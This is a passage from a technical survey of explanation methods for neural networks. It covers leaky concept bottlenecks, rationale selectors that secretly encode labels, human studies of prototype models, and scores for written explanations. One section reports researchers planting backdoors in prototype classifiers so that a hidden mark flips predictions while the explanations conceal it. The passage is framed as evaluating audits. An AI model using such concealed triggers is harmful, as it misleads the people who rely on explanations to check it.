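Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and people will not use an inaccurate model. He proposes to allow *benign* leakage. The representation of each concept should divide into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. Writing R for all the remainders together, two conditions must hold approximately:

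- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainders contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where "−i" means all concepts except i. What concept i adds to knowledge of the label is in the part that a correction changes.

To encourage this, he adds an intervention loss to training. For each example, the training procedure replaces all concept scores with their true values and penalizes the model if it still gets the label wrong. This promotes sufficiency for a simple reason. If corrections replace C̄ with the true concepts and leave R alone, the lowest loss that an ideal label predictor can reach is

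H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The model cannot change H(Y|C), so it can reduce the loss only by storing more useful information in R. The derivation assumes localization without proving it. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization happens anyway, because using the corrected values is simpler for a network than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

One experiment on the bird photographs used only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had a side channel of 500 unnamed activations in addition to its 22 concept scores. The comparison model had no side channel, and its label predictor was trained on the true concepts.

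| | Leaky model with intervention loss | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The leaky model also benefited more from corrections. To see whether it used the concepts in the same way as the non-leaky model, Espinosa Zarlenga compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, so the difference is within normal variation. A leaky model trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. He asks why the leaky model trained with that loss shouldn't count as interpretable if the non-leaky one does.

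The results show that corrections to a leaky model can still be useful, and that its concept scores can be as accurate as those of a non-leaky one. They are much weaker evidence that a reader of the 22 scores is well informed, for reasons that differ by metric.

Concept ROC-AUC measures only the named scores, so the 500 unnamed activations beside them need not affect it. The intervention loss trains the model to do something close to responding to corrections, so a good response is expected. Espinosa Zarlenga made an ordinary network respond to corrections by applying the loss to 22 of its neurons, without training them to predict the concepts. The overlap of the top five weights leaves out every weight below fifth place. If five concepts had a weight of 1 and each of the 500 unnamed activations had a weight of 0.05, the overlap could be perfect even though the unnamed weights would total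 25 and the five concept weights only 5.

Task accuracy most clearly indicates what the reader is missing. The leaky model must be right and the non-leaky model wrong on at least 25.7% of all the photographs. If disabling the leaky model's side channel reduced its accuracy to the non-leaky model's, at least 25.7% of its predictions would have to change, so its SIS could be no higher than 74.3%.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions. The 22 concepts do not determine the bird's actual species. But the non-leaky model's prediction depends only on its 22 concept scores, so a reader with the scores and the weights can work out the prediction, even when it is wrong. The leaky model can predict different species for two photographs with identical concept scores.

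These researchers disagree less about design than the titles of their papers suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, keeping the named representations minimal and putting the remaining useful information in a separate variable. This is similar to Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model, which has 500 unnamed activations. Because that model's label predictor is linear, a developer could add up the contributions of those activations and print the total beside the concepts, as in "yellow belly +1.2, black wing +0.8, unnamed +3.1". The reader would not know what the 3.1 refers to, but would know that the named concepts did not decide this case.

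## Selected words and features that give away the answer

A selector model can have a side channel even though its second network, the predictor, receives only the words or features that the reader also sees. The selector reads the whole input, and its choice of words or features can itself carry the answer.

### The design and its promise

In the model that Lei and colleagues built in 2016, the selector gives each word of a text a probability of selection. Training draws selections at random from these probabilities and adjusts both networks together to lower

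cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁·(number of selected words) + λ₂·(number of switches)

The penalty is λ₁ for each selected word plus λ₂ for each switch between a selected word and an adjacent unselected one. Three consecutive words from the middle of a text add 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three isolated words add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so the model learns to select short phrases. In one example, it selects "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" to explain a five-star rating for a beer's appearance.

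The predictor uses only the words shown to the reader, but the whole model's prediction can also depend on the other words, although the design is meant to prevent this. If changing an unselected word changes the selection, it can change the prediction too, and the reader will not see why.

### A predictor that counts words

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a model that keeps this promise and explains nothing:

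1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole film reviews.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier, then picks the first word of the review if the result is positive and the first two if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's result from the selected words.

The explanation is "The" for "The film was a joy" and "The film" for "The film was a bore". The predictor can get the label just by counting the selected words, so it is always right if the classifier is. The selections are also short and unbroken, as the cost formula requires.

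A reader would soon notice this code, but Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that is harder to spot. Its selector picks the three most positive words after a positive result and the three most negative after a negative one. These explanations look sensible, even though the hidden classifier still makes the decision. A single neural network could learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together, so an inspector would find no separate classifier.

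Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes in trained models. They gave a new classifier only the positions of the selected words and had it predict the original model's decision. For the design of Lei and colleagues, the classifier predicted the decision correctly 69.1% of the time on film reviews with two classes and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four. On a three-class dataset about clinical trials, it did no better than chance.

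Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the predictor may not use this signal. The signal could also have an innocent cause, for example if reviewers tend to put praise and criticism in different places. The test is easy to run, but a result near chance only rules out a code in the words' positions, not in the choice of words.

### Why a penalty on length favours a code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that joint training can reward a selector for encoding the label in its choice of features. The lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that each additional selected feature raises the penalty. Under these assumptions, the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input.

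Suppose each class is assigned a different feature. The selector determines the class from the full input and picks the feature assigned to it. The predictor ignores that feature's value and identifies the class by which feature is visible. This gives perfect accuracy with one feature, so a solution that shows two or more relevant features is no more accurate and incurs a larger penalty. The penalty meant to keep explanations short enough to read therefore favours uninformative ones.

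An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are 785 ways to select at most one pixel, and a code for the ten digits needs only ten of them. There are 307,721 ways to select up to two pixels, which a selector can use to signal degrees of certainty as well. Jethani and colleagues use this to extend the argument to labels that the input does not fully determine. The lemma describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

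A second lemma concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will die. If the test is normal, a chest x-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector can give the predictor the relevant image and omit the troponin result, because the predictor can infer that result from which image it receives.

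### Scoring selections with an independent evaluator

Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X:

1. For every training example, hide each feature with a probability of one half, regardless of what the input contains.
2. Train a new network, the evaluator, to predict the label from the features that remain.
3. Run the selector model on test data and keep its selections.
4. Give these selections to the evaluator and measure its accuracy.
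5. Compare this with the selector model's own accuracy. A large drop suggests that the predictor was relying on a code.

The evaluator cannot use the code because it was trained on randomly chosen features. The pattern of visible features contained no information about the label, so the evaluator could learn only from their values. Given "The" or "The film", it would be right about half the time. An older test, ROAR, trains its evaluating network on inputs altered according to the model's selections, so this network can also learn the code.

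Jethani and colleagues applied EVAL-X to two earlier selector models, L2X and INVASE, and to their own, REAL-X. REAL-X trains its predictor on randomly hidden features, like the evaluator, so the predictor and selector cannot develop a code together. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains both parts jointly. The results for handwritten digits were:

| Model | Own accuracy | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
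|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Its predictor identified 96% of the digits from that pixel, but the evaluator did no better than always predicting the most common digit. BASE-X indicated some ones and sevens by selecting few pixels or none.

On chest x-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four models' selections for 50 x-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29.

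A weakness of EVAL-X is that its evaluator is rarely trained on very small selections. Hiding each of 784 pixels with a probability of one half almost always leaves between 350 and 434 visible. A low score for a selection of five pixels could partly reflect the evaluator's lack of training on such inputs. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with separate models, one trained on each possible subset of features, and found similar results, but that data had only 11 features. This problem hardly affects the L2X result, since one background pixel cannot identify a digit.

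### Codes made of plausible words

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a simple way to pass EVAL-X. They ran an ordinary classifier on a film review, then selected the words in the review most typical of the predicted label. The classifier was 92.5% accurate. The evaluator was 61.5% accurate with one selected word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. They treated a drop of more than 10% from the classifier's accuracy as a sign of encoding, so ten words were enough to pass.

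These selections resemble the disguised version that Zheng and colleagues describe. Words like "wonderful" do indicate a positive review, so the evaluator is right to use them. EVAL-X does not show whether the classifier made its decision before selecting those words, perhaps based on something else in the review.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a general definition. An explanation encodes if the fact that the selector chose these features adds information about the label to someone who already knows their values:

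P(label | values shown, selector chose them) ≠ P(label | values shown)

In the word-counting model, a review that begins "The film" could be positive or negative. But if the selector chose exactly those two words, the prediction must be negative, so the explanation encodes the prediction in the choice of words. To test a model rather than the data, the tester uses the model's predictions as the labels.

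The troponin example shows what EVAL-X misses under this definition. Suppose troponin is abnormal in half of all patients, and each image independently looks alarming half the time. In 90% of cases, the relevant image correctly indicates whether the patient will die, and the other image is irrelevant. The selector shows only the relevant image.

A reader who sees an alarming heart scan but doesn't know how the selector works should estimate the risk of death at 70%, midway between 90% if the scan is relevant and 50% if it isn't. A reader who knows that the selector shows the scan only when troponin is abnormal should estimate it at 90%, because they can infer the result of a blood test that the explanation doesn't mention.

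Puli and colleagues analyse a distribution with exactly these probabilities. They score EVAL-X by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label, so values closer to zero are better. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and the fact of selection, given the values shown. It is zero only if the explanation does not encode. With α = 20, the value they used in their experiments, the scores for this example are:

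| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The relevant image only | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always the heart scan | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always troponin | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first, and Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if a developer allows only one feature, the explanation in the first row is ruled out, and EVAL-X favours the one that encodes. STRIPE-X ranks that explanation last, and with a large enough α, it always scores an encoding explanation below every non-encoding one.

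The theorem doesn't contradict the results of Hsia and colleagues, because it assumes an evaluator with access to the exact probabilities. They used a trained evaluator and measured its accuracy, which doesn't measure the evaluator's confidence.

### STRIPE-X in use

To estimate φ, a tester trains another network to predict whether the selector would choose a given set of features. If adding the label to the feature values improves this prediction, the selection encodes information about the label beyond what those values provide. When α = 20, any error in estimating φ is multiplied by 20, so an error of 0.05 would lower the score of a harmless explanation by a full point.

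Puli and colleagues tested the measure on images made of four patches. The colour of one patch determined whether the upper or lower animal picture supplied the label, "cat" or "dog". When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it always selected the animal picture that supplied the label and left out the coloured patch. EVAL-X scored this selection at −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same picture. STRIPE-X scored it at −0.87, worse than the −0.61 for always showing the same picture. Training the predictor separately therefore does not prevent encoding when the limit allows too few features for a complete explanation.

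They also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on short artificial reviews. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The researchers asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and all the words it had based its choice on.

In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69, which is the score an evaluator would get using only how common each label is. This result comes from one older model with one prompt, but it shows that asking for a complete selection may not produce one.

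### Predict first, select second, verify third

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design in which a predictor classifies the full text before any words are selected. A selector then picks words that support the result, and the predictor must reach the same result from those words alone. The selection can't lower accuracy because the original decision doesn't depend on it. In figures they collected for nine datasets, the older design of Lei and colleagues made between 7% and 160% more errors than a comparable model that read the full text.

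The verification step excludes most arbitrary codes, since a predictor trained on ordinary text is unlikely to treat "The" as praise. But if the predictor labels any uninformative text as negative, "The film" would pass as evidence for every negative prediction. A developer should therefore also check what the predictor outputs when given no words.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a model should collect evidence without bias before it makes a prediction, and that readers need to understand how the selector works. They replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They were right for 45 of 80 pairs, compared with about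 40 expected from guessing.

They also object that the verification step gives the predictor fragments unlike the text it was trained on. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly selected fragments in training.

Under the new order, editing the selected words no longer changes the prediction, so the selection fails Gao and colleagues' test for an intrinsic explanation. It may also count as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, because the selector chooses words to match a prediction based on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the selected words may leave out some of what the predictor used. They guarantee only that the words support the decision, and readers who don't know this could mistake the words for everything it was based on.

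### A classifier that never trains on the selections

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single network that reads the full text, predicts its class and gives every word a relevance score for each class. Training then creates two altered versions of the text, one with only the relevant words and one without them, and adjusts the scores so that the network predicts the correct class from the first version but not from the second. The classifier itself learns only from full texts, so it cannot learn a code from the selections.

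On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß's model had an F1 score of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for the older design of Lei and colleagues. Brinner and Zarrieß also measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability of the correct class falls after removing the highest-scoring words. It was 0.851 for their model and 0.210 for the older design.

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can inflate comprehensiveness by adding a component that recognises texts with missing words and lowers the model's confidence in them. For one model, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Brinner and Zarrieß's training directly rewards a fall in confidence when the relevant words are missing, although nothing suggests that they added a similar component.

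Training a self-explaining model also doesn't require the explanation to include words that determine which other words matter. Suppose a review calls the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", but its last sentence says to swap the two adjectives, so the review is positive. The word "resplendent" alone is enough for a positive prediction, and removing it leaves no reason for one. The explanation can therefore satisfy both training goals without including the last sentence, and a further penalty on the number of words marked as relevant encourages the model to leave it out.

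## Whether people see the similarity that prototype models report

Prototype models such as ProtoPNet show matching image patches side by side, on the assumption that readers will see what the patches have in common. Readers may not see it, because the network measures similarity using its internal representations of the patches, while readers judge it by eye.

### How the network measures similarity

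ProtoPNet converts a photograph into a coarse grid, for example seven cells by seven, and describes each cell with a list of numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same length. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give the formula for the similarity between a cell z and a prototype p:

similarity = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

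Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two lists, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.1. For each prototype, the model uses only the highest similarity anywhere in the grid when it computes the weighted sum for each class. The usual model for the 200 bird species has ten prototypes per species.

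Training moves every prototype onto the nearest cell from a training photograph of its class, so there is a real patch to display. The original software marks the matching region in a new photograph by enlarging the grid of similarities and drawing a rectangle around the strongest area. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows an example where the rectangle includes part of the subject even though the strongest similarity is in the background.

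This procedure does not require matching patches to look alike. A prediction is correct if the image is closer to the prototypes of its own class than to those of other classes, even if all of them are far away. Davoodi and colleagues trained one such model, TesNet, to distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals, using one prototype per group. It was about 88% accurate, but the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

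Prototype models can also give low similarity scores where people see a close match. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, describe an experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues compressed images or added noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet's similarity scores fell drastically, although the images would have looked much the same to a person.

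### What 950 people made of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to test these models on people. It compared four methods in 19 studies, with 950 participants recruited online, 50 for each study. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are prototype models. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branching point whether the image contains that point's prototype. The other two, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps of the image regions that mattered to the prediction. GradCAM produces its heatmaps after a model has made its prediction, while BagNet computes its predictions from the heatmaps.

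In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks because someone who recognised the bird could otherwise have checked the name and ignored the explanation.

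The table gives the results for bird photographs. The last column covers only images that the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct option picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

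In the study's best-known results, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing and chose correctly among four options only 40% of the time. Both figures combine all the methods, including tests of the heatmaps on everyday photographs, so the rows above are a better guide to prototype models. ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat, since participants accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For ProtoTree the difference was 3 points. In the distinction task, the post-hoc method did better than all three self-explaining models.

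Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They may be right, but participants may simply have assumed that a computer is usually right. The study had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Participants did value explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations to one with them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

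Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. This is the most direct evidence that the model's similarity scores don't reflect what people see as similar.

The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker than it sounds. Its scores are not comparable across images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, where a negative number indicates agreement. They found correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) in one task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the other, neither statistically significant. However, these p-values suggest only about ten data points. With so few, a correlation of −0.52 is compatible with either no agreement or a good deal of it.

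### How far the explanations had to shrink

A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. Kim and colleagues showed participants little more than the matched patches. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps to reach a prediction, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. So in the final version of the distinction task, participants saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two, by judging whether each prototype was present in the image.

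This makes ProtoTree's poor result more informative. Two yes-or-no decisions lead to four possible species, so someone who tossed a coin at each node would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 33.8% of the time, which corresponds to about 58% accuracy at each node if both nodes are equally hard and the judgements are independent. At that rate, someone making ten decisions would reach the right species 0.4% of the time. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree, so the tree structure itself was not the obstacle.

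The effect of simplifying ProtoPNet's explanations is harder to predict. The missing scores and weights are part of the model's calculation, so people might have chosen better if they had seen them, but the patches would not have looked any more alike.

### Clear prototypes, unconvincing matches

A prototype can be unhelpful even before anyone compares it with a new image. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) asked 15 people about prototypes for ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful for identifying the class. Yet participants guessed the class correctly from its prototypes 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. One or two recognisable patches are probably enough to pick a snowmobile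 out of ten options, even if the other patches show only snow.

ProtoTree's low figures are partly due to its design. A prototype near the top of the tree separates large groups of classes, so it need not resemble the class at the end of the path. But Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also found odd matches in artificial images of simple shapes, where what a person would look for is obvious. In one tree, a prototype showing the edges of a cube matched a sphere. In a ProtoPNet trained on similar images, all the prototypes for one class showed background, yet the model was still highly accurate.

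Davoodi and colleagues ran a larger study with online workers, covering six prototype models and three datasets (birds, cars, and cats and dogs). They criticise HIVE for using graded ratings, which people use differently, and for showing ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles. Their own participants saw outlines that followed the heatmap, and chose one of two items, "both", or "none".

Participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of its subject in one experiment, and whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing in another. In a third, participants had to work out the model's prediction from its ten most active prototypes.

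| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Predictions worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The first two columns show that nearly all of TesNet's prototypes made sense on their own, but people accepted fewer than half of its matches. No other model did better on matches. The prototypes tested were the ones that mattered most for the prediction, so unimportant prototypes can't explain the low acceptance.

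The wording may have lowered the acceptance rates somewhat, because it asked participants to select the closer of two pairs, so they could pass over a fair match for a better one. But if they had always selected exactly one pair, the average rate would be 50%. Every model's rate is below that, so participants must have answered "none" more often than "both". A more serious problem is that the models had matched all the pairs, apart from a few quality checks. Adding random pairs of bird patches would show how much of the 40% is due to the model's matching and how much to birds resembling each other.

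The high figures in the last column are weak evidence of visual similarity. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence value, so participants could find the answer by seeing which class number came up most, without looking at the pictures. This was harder with ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

### Birds explained by car parts

If people often can't see why two patches match, they may not notice when the displayed patches have been chosen badly or dishonestly. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced all the prototypes of a bird classifier, ProtoViT, with patches from photographs of cars. Three versions of the model were 84.5% to 87.2% accurate with bird prototypes and 77.8% to 85.7% accurate with car prototypes. In one explanation, the most important evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and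 a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

As with random concept names, accuracy is hardly any indication that the explanation has lost its meaning. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable, which is a stronger claim than this experiment can support. Some matches have an evident basis, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork, and "blue, like that car" could be a fair account of what the network detected. But the display doesn't show whether colour, shape or something else produced the match.

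Most readers would notice a prototype that showed a headlight. They would be less likely to notice prototypes from bird species the model was never trained to recognise. With those prototypes, accuracy was 79.7% to 85.6%.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a newer prototype model, which they had trained to classify skin lesions and bone x-rays. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the prediction when a certain mark appears in the image. The mark changed between 75% and 97% of predictions, depending on the model and the type of attack, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about six percentage points. In many cases the explanation did not highlight the mark. One type of attack barely changed the explanation, and the other produced false evidence for the new prediction.

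Inspecting all the prototypes beforehand would not have revealed the backdoor, because the prototypes came from images without the mark. The attacks require control over the model's training, so they matter most to a buyer who relies on explanations to check a supplier's model. Baniecki and Biecek did not test whether people would spot either manipulation. They expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to manipulate in these ways, but did not test this.

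### Newer designs and their measurements

Developers have changed how prototype models are trained to bring the similarity they compute closer to what people see. PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered views of the same image patch and learns to assign both views to the same prototype. Changes that hardly matter to a person, such as a little more brightness, should then have little effect on which prototype the network assigns.

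Schlinge and colleagues compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on 22 measures, 13 of them new. For several measures, they altered an image slightly and recorded how far each prototype's score and location changed. For others, they checked whether different prototypes responded to different places, or how much of the highlighted region was background. PIP-Net did best overall. Its prototypes were the most stable and the most distinct from one another, and it was the most accurate on the bird images, at 74.0% compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet.

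A stable prototype may still lack a single recognisable meaning. To measure this, Schlinge and colleagues recorded which annotated body parts fell inside a prototype's highlighted region across the test images. The resulting consistency score was low for all three models, though slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype that seems to show a beak in one photograph may cover a wing in the next. The formula averages over body parts, so a low score is evidence of such mixing only if the average leaves out parts that the prototype never covers. The comparison may also disadvantage PIP-Net, which normally uses a finer grid than the seven-by-seven one in these tests.

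This evaluation involved no people, and automatic measures can be a poor substitute for them. Kim and colleagues found correlations close to zero between three automatic measures of heatmap quality and their participants' confidence in the predictions. Measurements on ordinary images would also miss a backdoor such as the one Baniecki and Biecek hid in PIP-Net, the model with the best scores.

### The argument from human thinking

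Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that prototypes suit the way people think. They draw on Eleanor Rosch's theory that people sort things into categories by comparing them with a typical example, and on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. In their view, comparing a case with a prototype is fast, while weighing dozens of separate features is slow. They focus on tabular data, where a prototype might be a home of at least 250 m², within 2 km of the centre and built since 2020, which a reader can understand as "luxury property".

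Karolczak and Stefanowski argue from psychology and do not report a new test on people. They cite the study by Davoodi and colleagues as evidence that prototypes improve interpretability, but that study did not compare people who had prototypes with people who didn't, and its participants rejected most of the matches. Karolczak and Stefanowski also acknowledge that the cognitive benefits remain "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings", and that nobody has yet made this kind of prototype work well for tabular data in general.

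One part of their argument depends on people seeing the similarity that the model computes. They expect a prototype that looks wrong to warn the reader to stop and think. This warning is only useful if it is rare when the model is right. Nearly all the image classifiers in Davoodi and colleagues' study were at least 70% accurate, yet people accepted at most 43% of their matches, so correct predictions would often trigger the warning. Tabular prototypes with explicit limits, such as "at least 250 m²", might avoid this problem because the reader can check them exactly.

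They also suggest that a large distance from every prototype can warn users that an input is unlike the training data. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested this on a ProtoPNet trained on 150 bird species. Distance to the nearest prototype separated birds from photographs of house numbers with a ROC-AUC of 95.8%, but separated the known species from 50 new ones with a ROC-AUC of only 69.1%. PIP-Net did worse on a much easier task. When Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to their skin-lesion and x-ray PIP-Net models, the models classified about 65% of the photographs as familiar.

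## Whether a written explanation says more than the answer does

Some models explain their answers in sentences that can be true and fluent but add nothing to the answer. For example, a model might have to decide whether "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". It answers "contradiction" and explains that the sentences contradict each other because one cannot be true if the other is. A reader could guess the answer from this explanation without seeing the two sentences, but would learn nothing about this pair, because the explanation fits every contradiction. The person who explained the pair for a dataset wrote that holding a stick implies using one's hands, which shows why these sentences conflict.

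In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues collected written explanations from online workers for a large set of sentence pairs. Each pair has a label for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, and the workers explained the label. Many used formulas such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", so the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten. A classifier given only the explanations still identified the label 96.83% of the time.

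A good explanation can also give the label away, as the one about the stick does. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, quotes the view that label-specific templates are a natural consequence of this task. A useful measure has to exclude the restated label and count only the information that remains.

Word overlap with human explanations, a common measure at the time, can't show whether an explanation says more than the answer does. Explanations from Camburu and colleagues' first model overlapped with human explanations about as much as human explanations overlapped with one another (22.40 against 22.51). But when the researchers checked a sample of pairs that the model had labelled correctly, only 34.68% of its explanations were correct.

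In their second design, a model wrote the explanation first, and a separate network predicted the label from that text alone. The best version gave correct explanations for 64.27% of its correct answers, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Because the label depends on the text, the explanation passes Gao and colleagues' test for an intrinsic method. However, the second network may need only the explanation's sentence template. "X implies Y" reveals the label whatever X and Y are, much as a selector's choice of words can reveal it.

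### Prediction with and without the explanation

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer. Their reader was T5, a small language model. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) takes five steps:

1. Train the reader to predict the model's answers from the input and the explanation, sometimes hiding one of them so that it learns to use both.
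2. For each test item, record whether the reader is right with both, with the input alone, and with the explanation alone.
3. Compute the item's gain. It is 1 if the reader is right only with the explanation added, −1 if adding the explanation makes a right prediction wrong, and 0 otherwise.
4. Put the item in the "leaking" group if the reader was right from the explanation alone, and in the "non-leaking" group if not. ("Leaking" here means giving the answer away, not carrying information beyond a named concept.)
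5. Average the gains within each group, then average the two results:

LAS = ½·(average gain of leaking items + average gain of non-leaking items)

Suppose 80 leaking items have an average gain of 0.35 and 20 non-leaking items have an average gain of −0.05. The average gain over all 100 items is (80·0.35 − 20·0.05)/100 = 0.27. LAS is lower, at (0.35 − 0.05)/2 = 0.15, because it weights the two groups equally.

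In the experiments, human explanations had an LAS of 4.31 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 14.73 on commonsense questions. The best model, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer before a classifier chose an answer, scored 6.74 and 10.32. Another model's explanations let the reader predict 99.97% of its answers on the sentence pairs, but its LAS there was only 4.34, with a margin of error of 4.12.

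Hase and colleagues also asked online workers to rate explanations. The ratings did not follow LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. Overall ratings can therefore reward the failure that LAS is meant to control for. More specific questions might help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), three PhD students rated non-redundancy separately from overall quality.

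LAS reduces the influence of restated answers but does not remove it. If a reader is right 60% of the time from the input alone, the explanation "The answer is B" raises this to 100%. The leaking group then gains 0.40, the most any explanation could achieve. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of human explanations for the sentence pairs leak, so the remaining 3% would determine half the score. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

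### Information beyond a restatement

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with a vacuous sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. If the question asks where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous sentence states that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The explanation is scored only on what it adds to that sentence.

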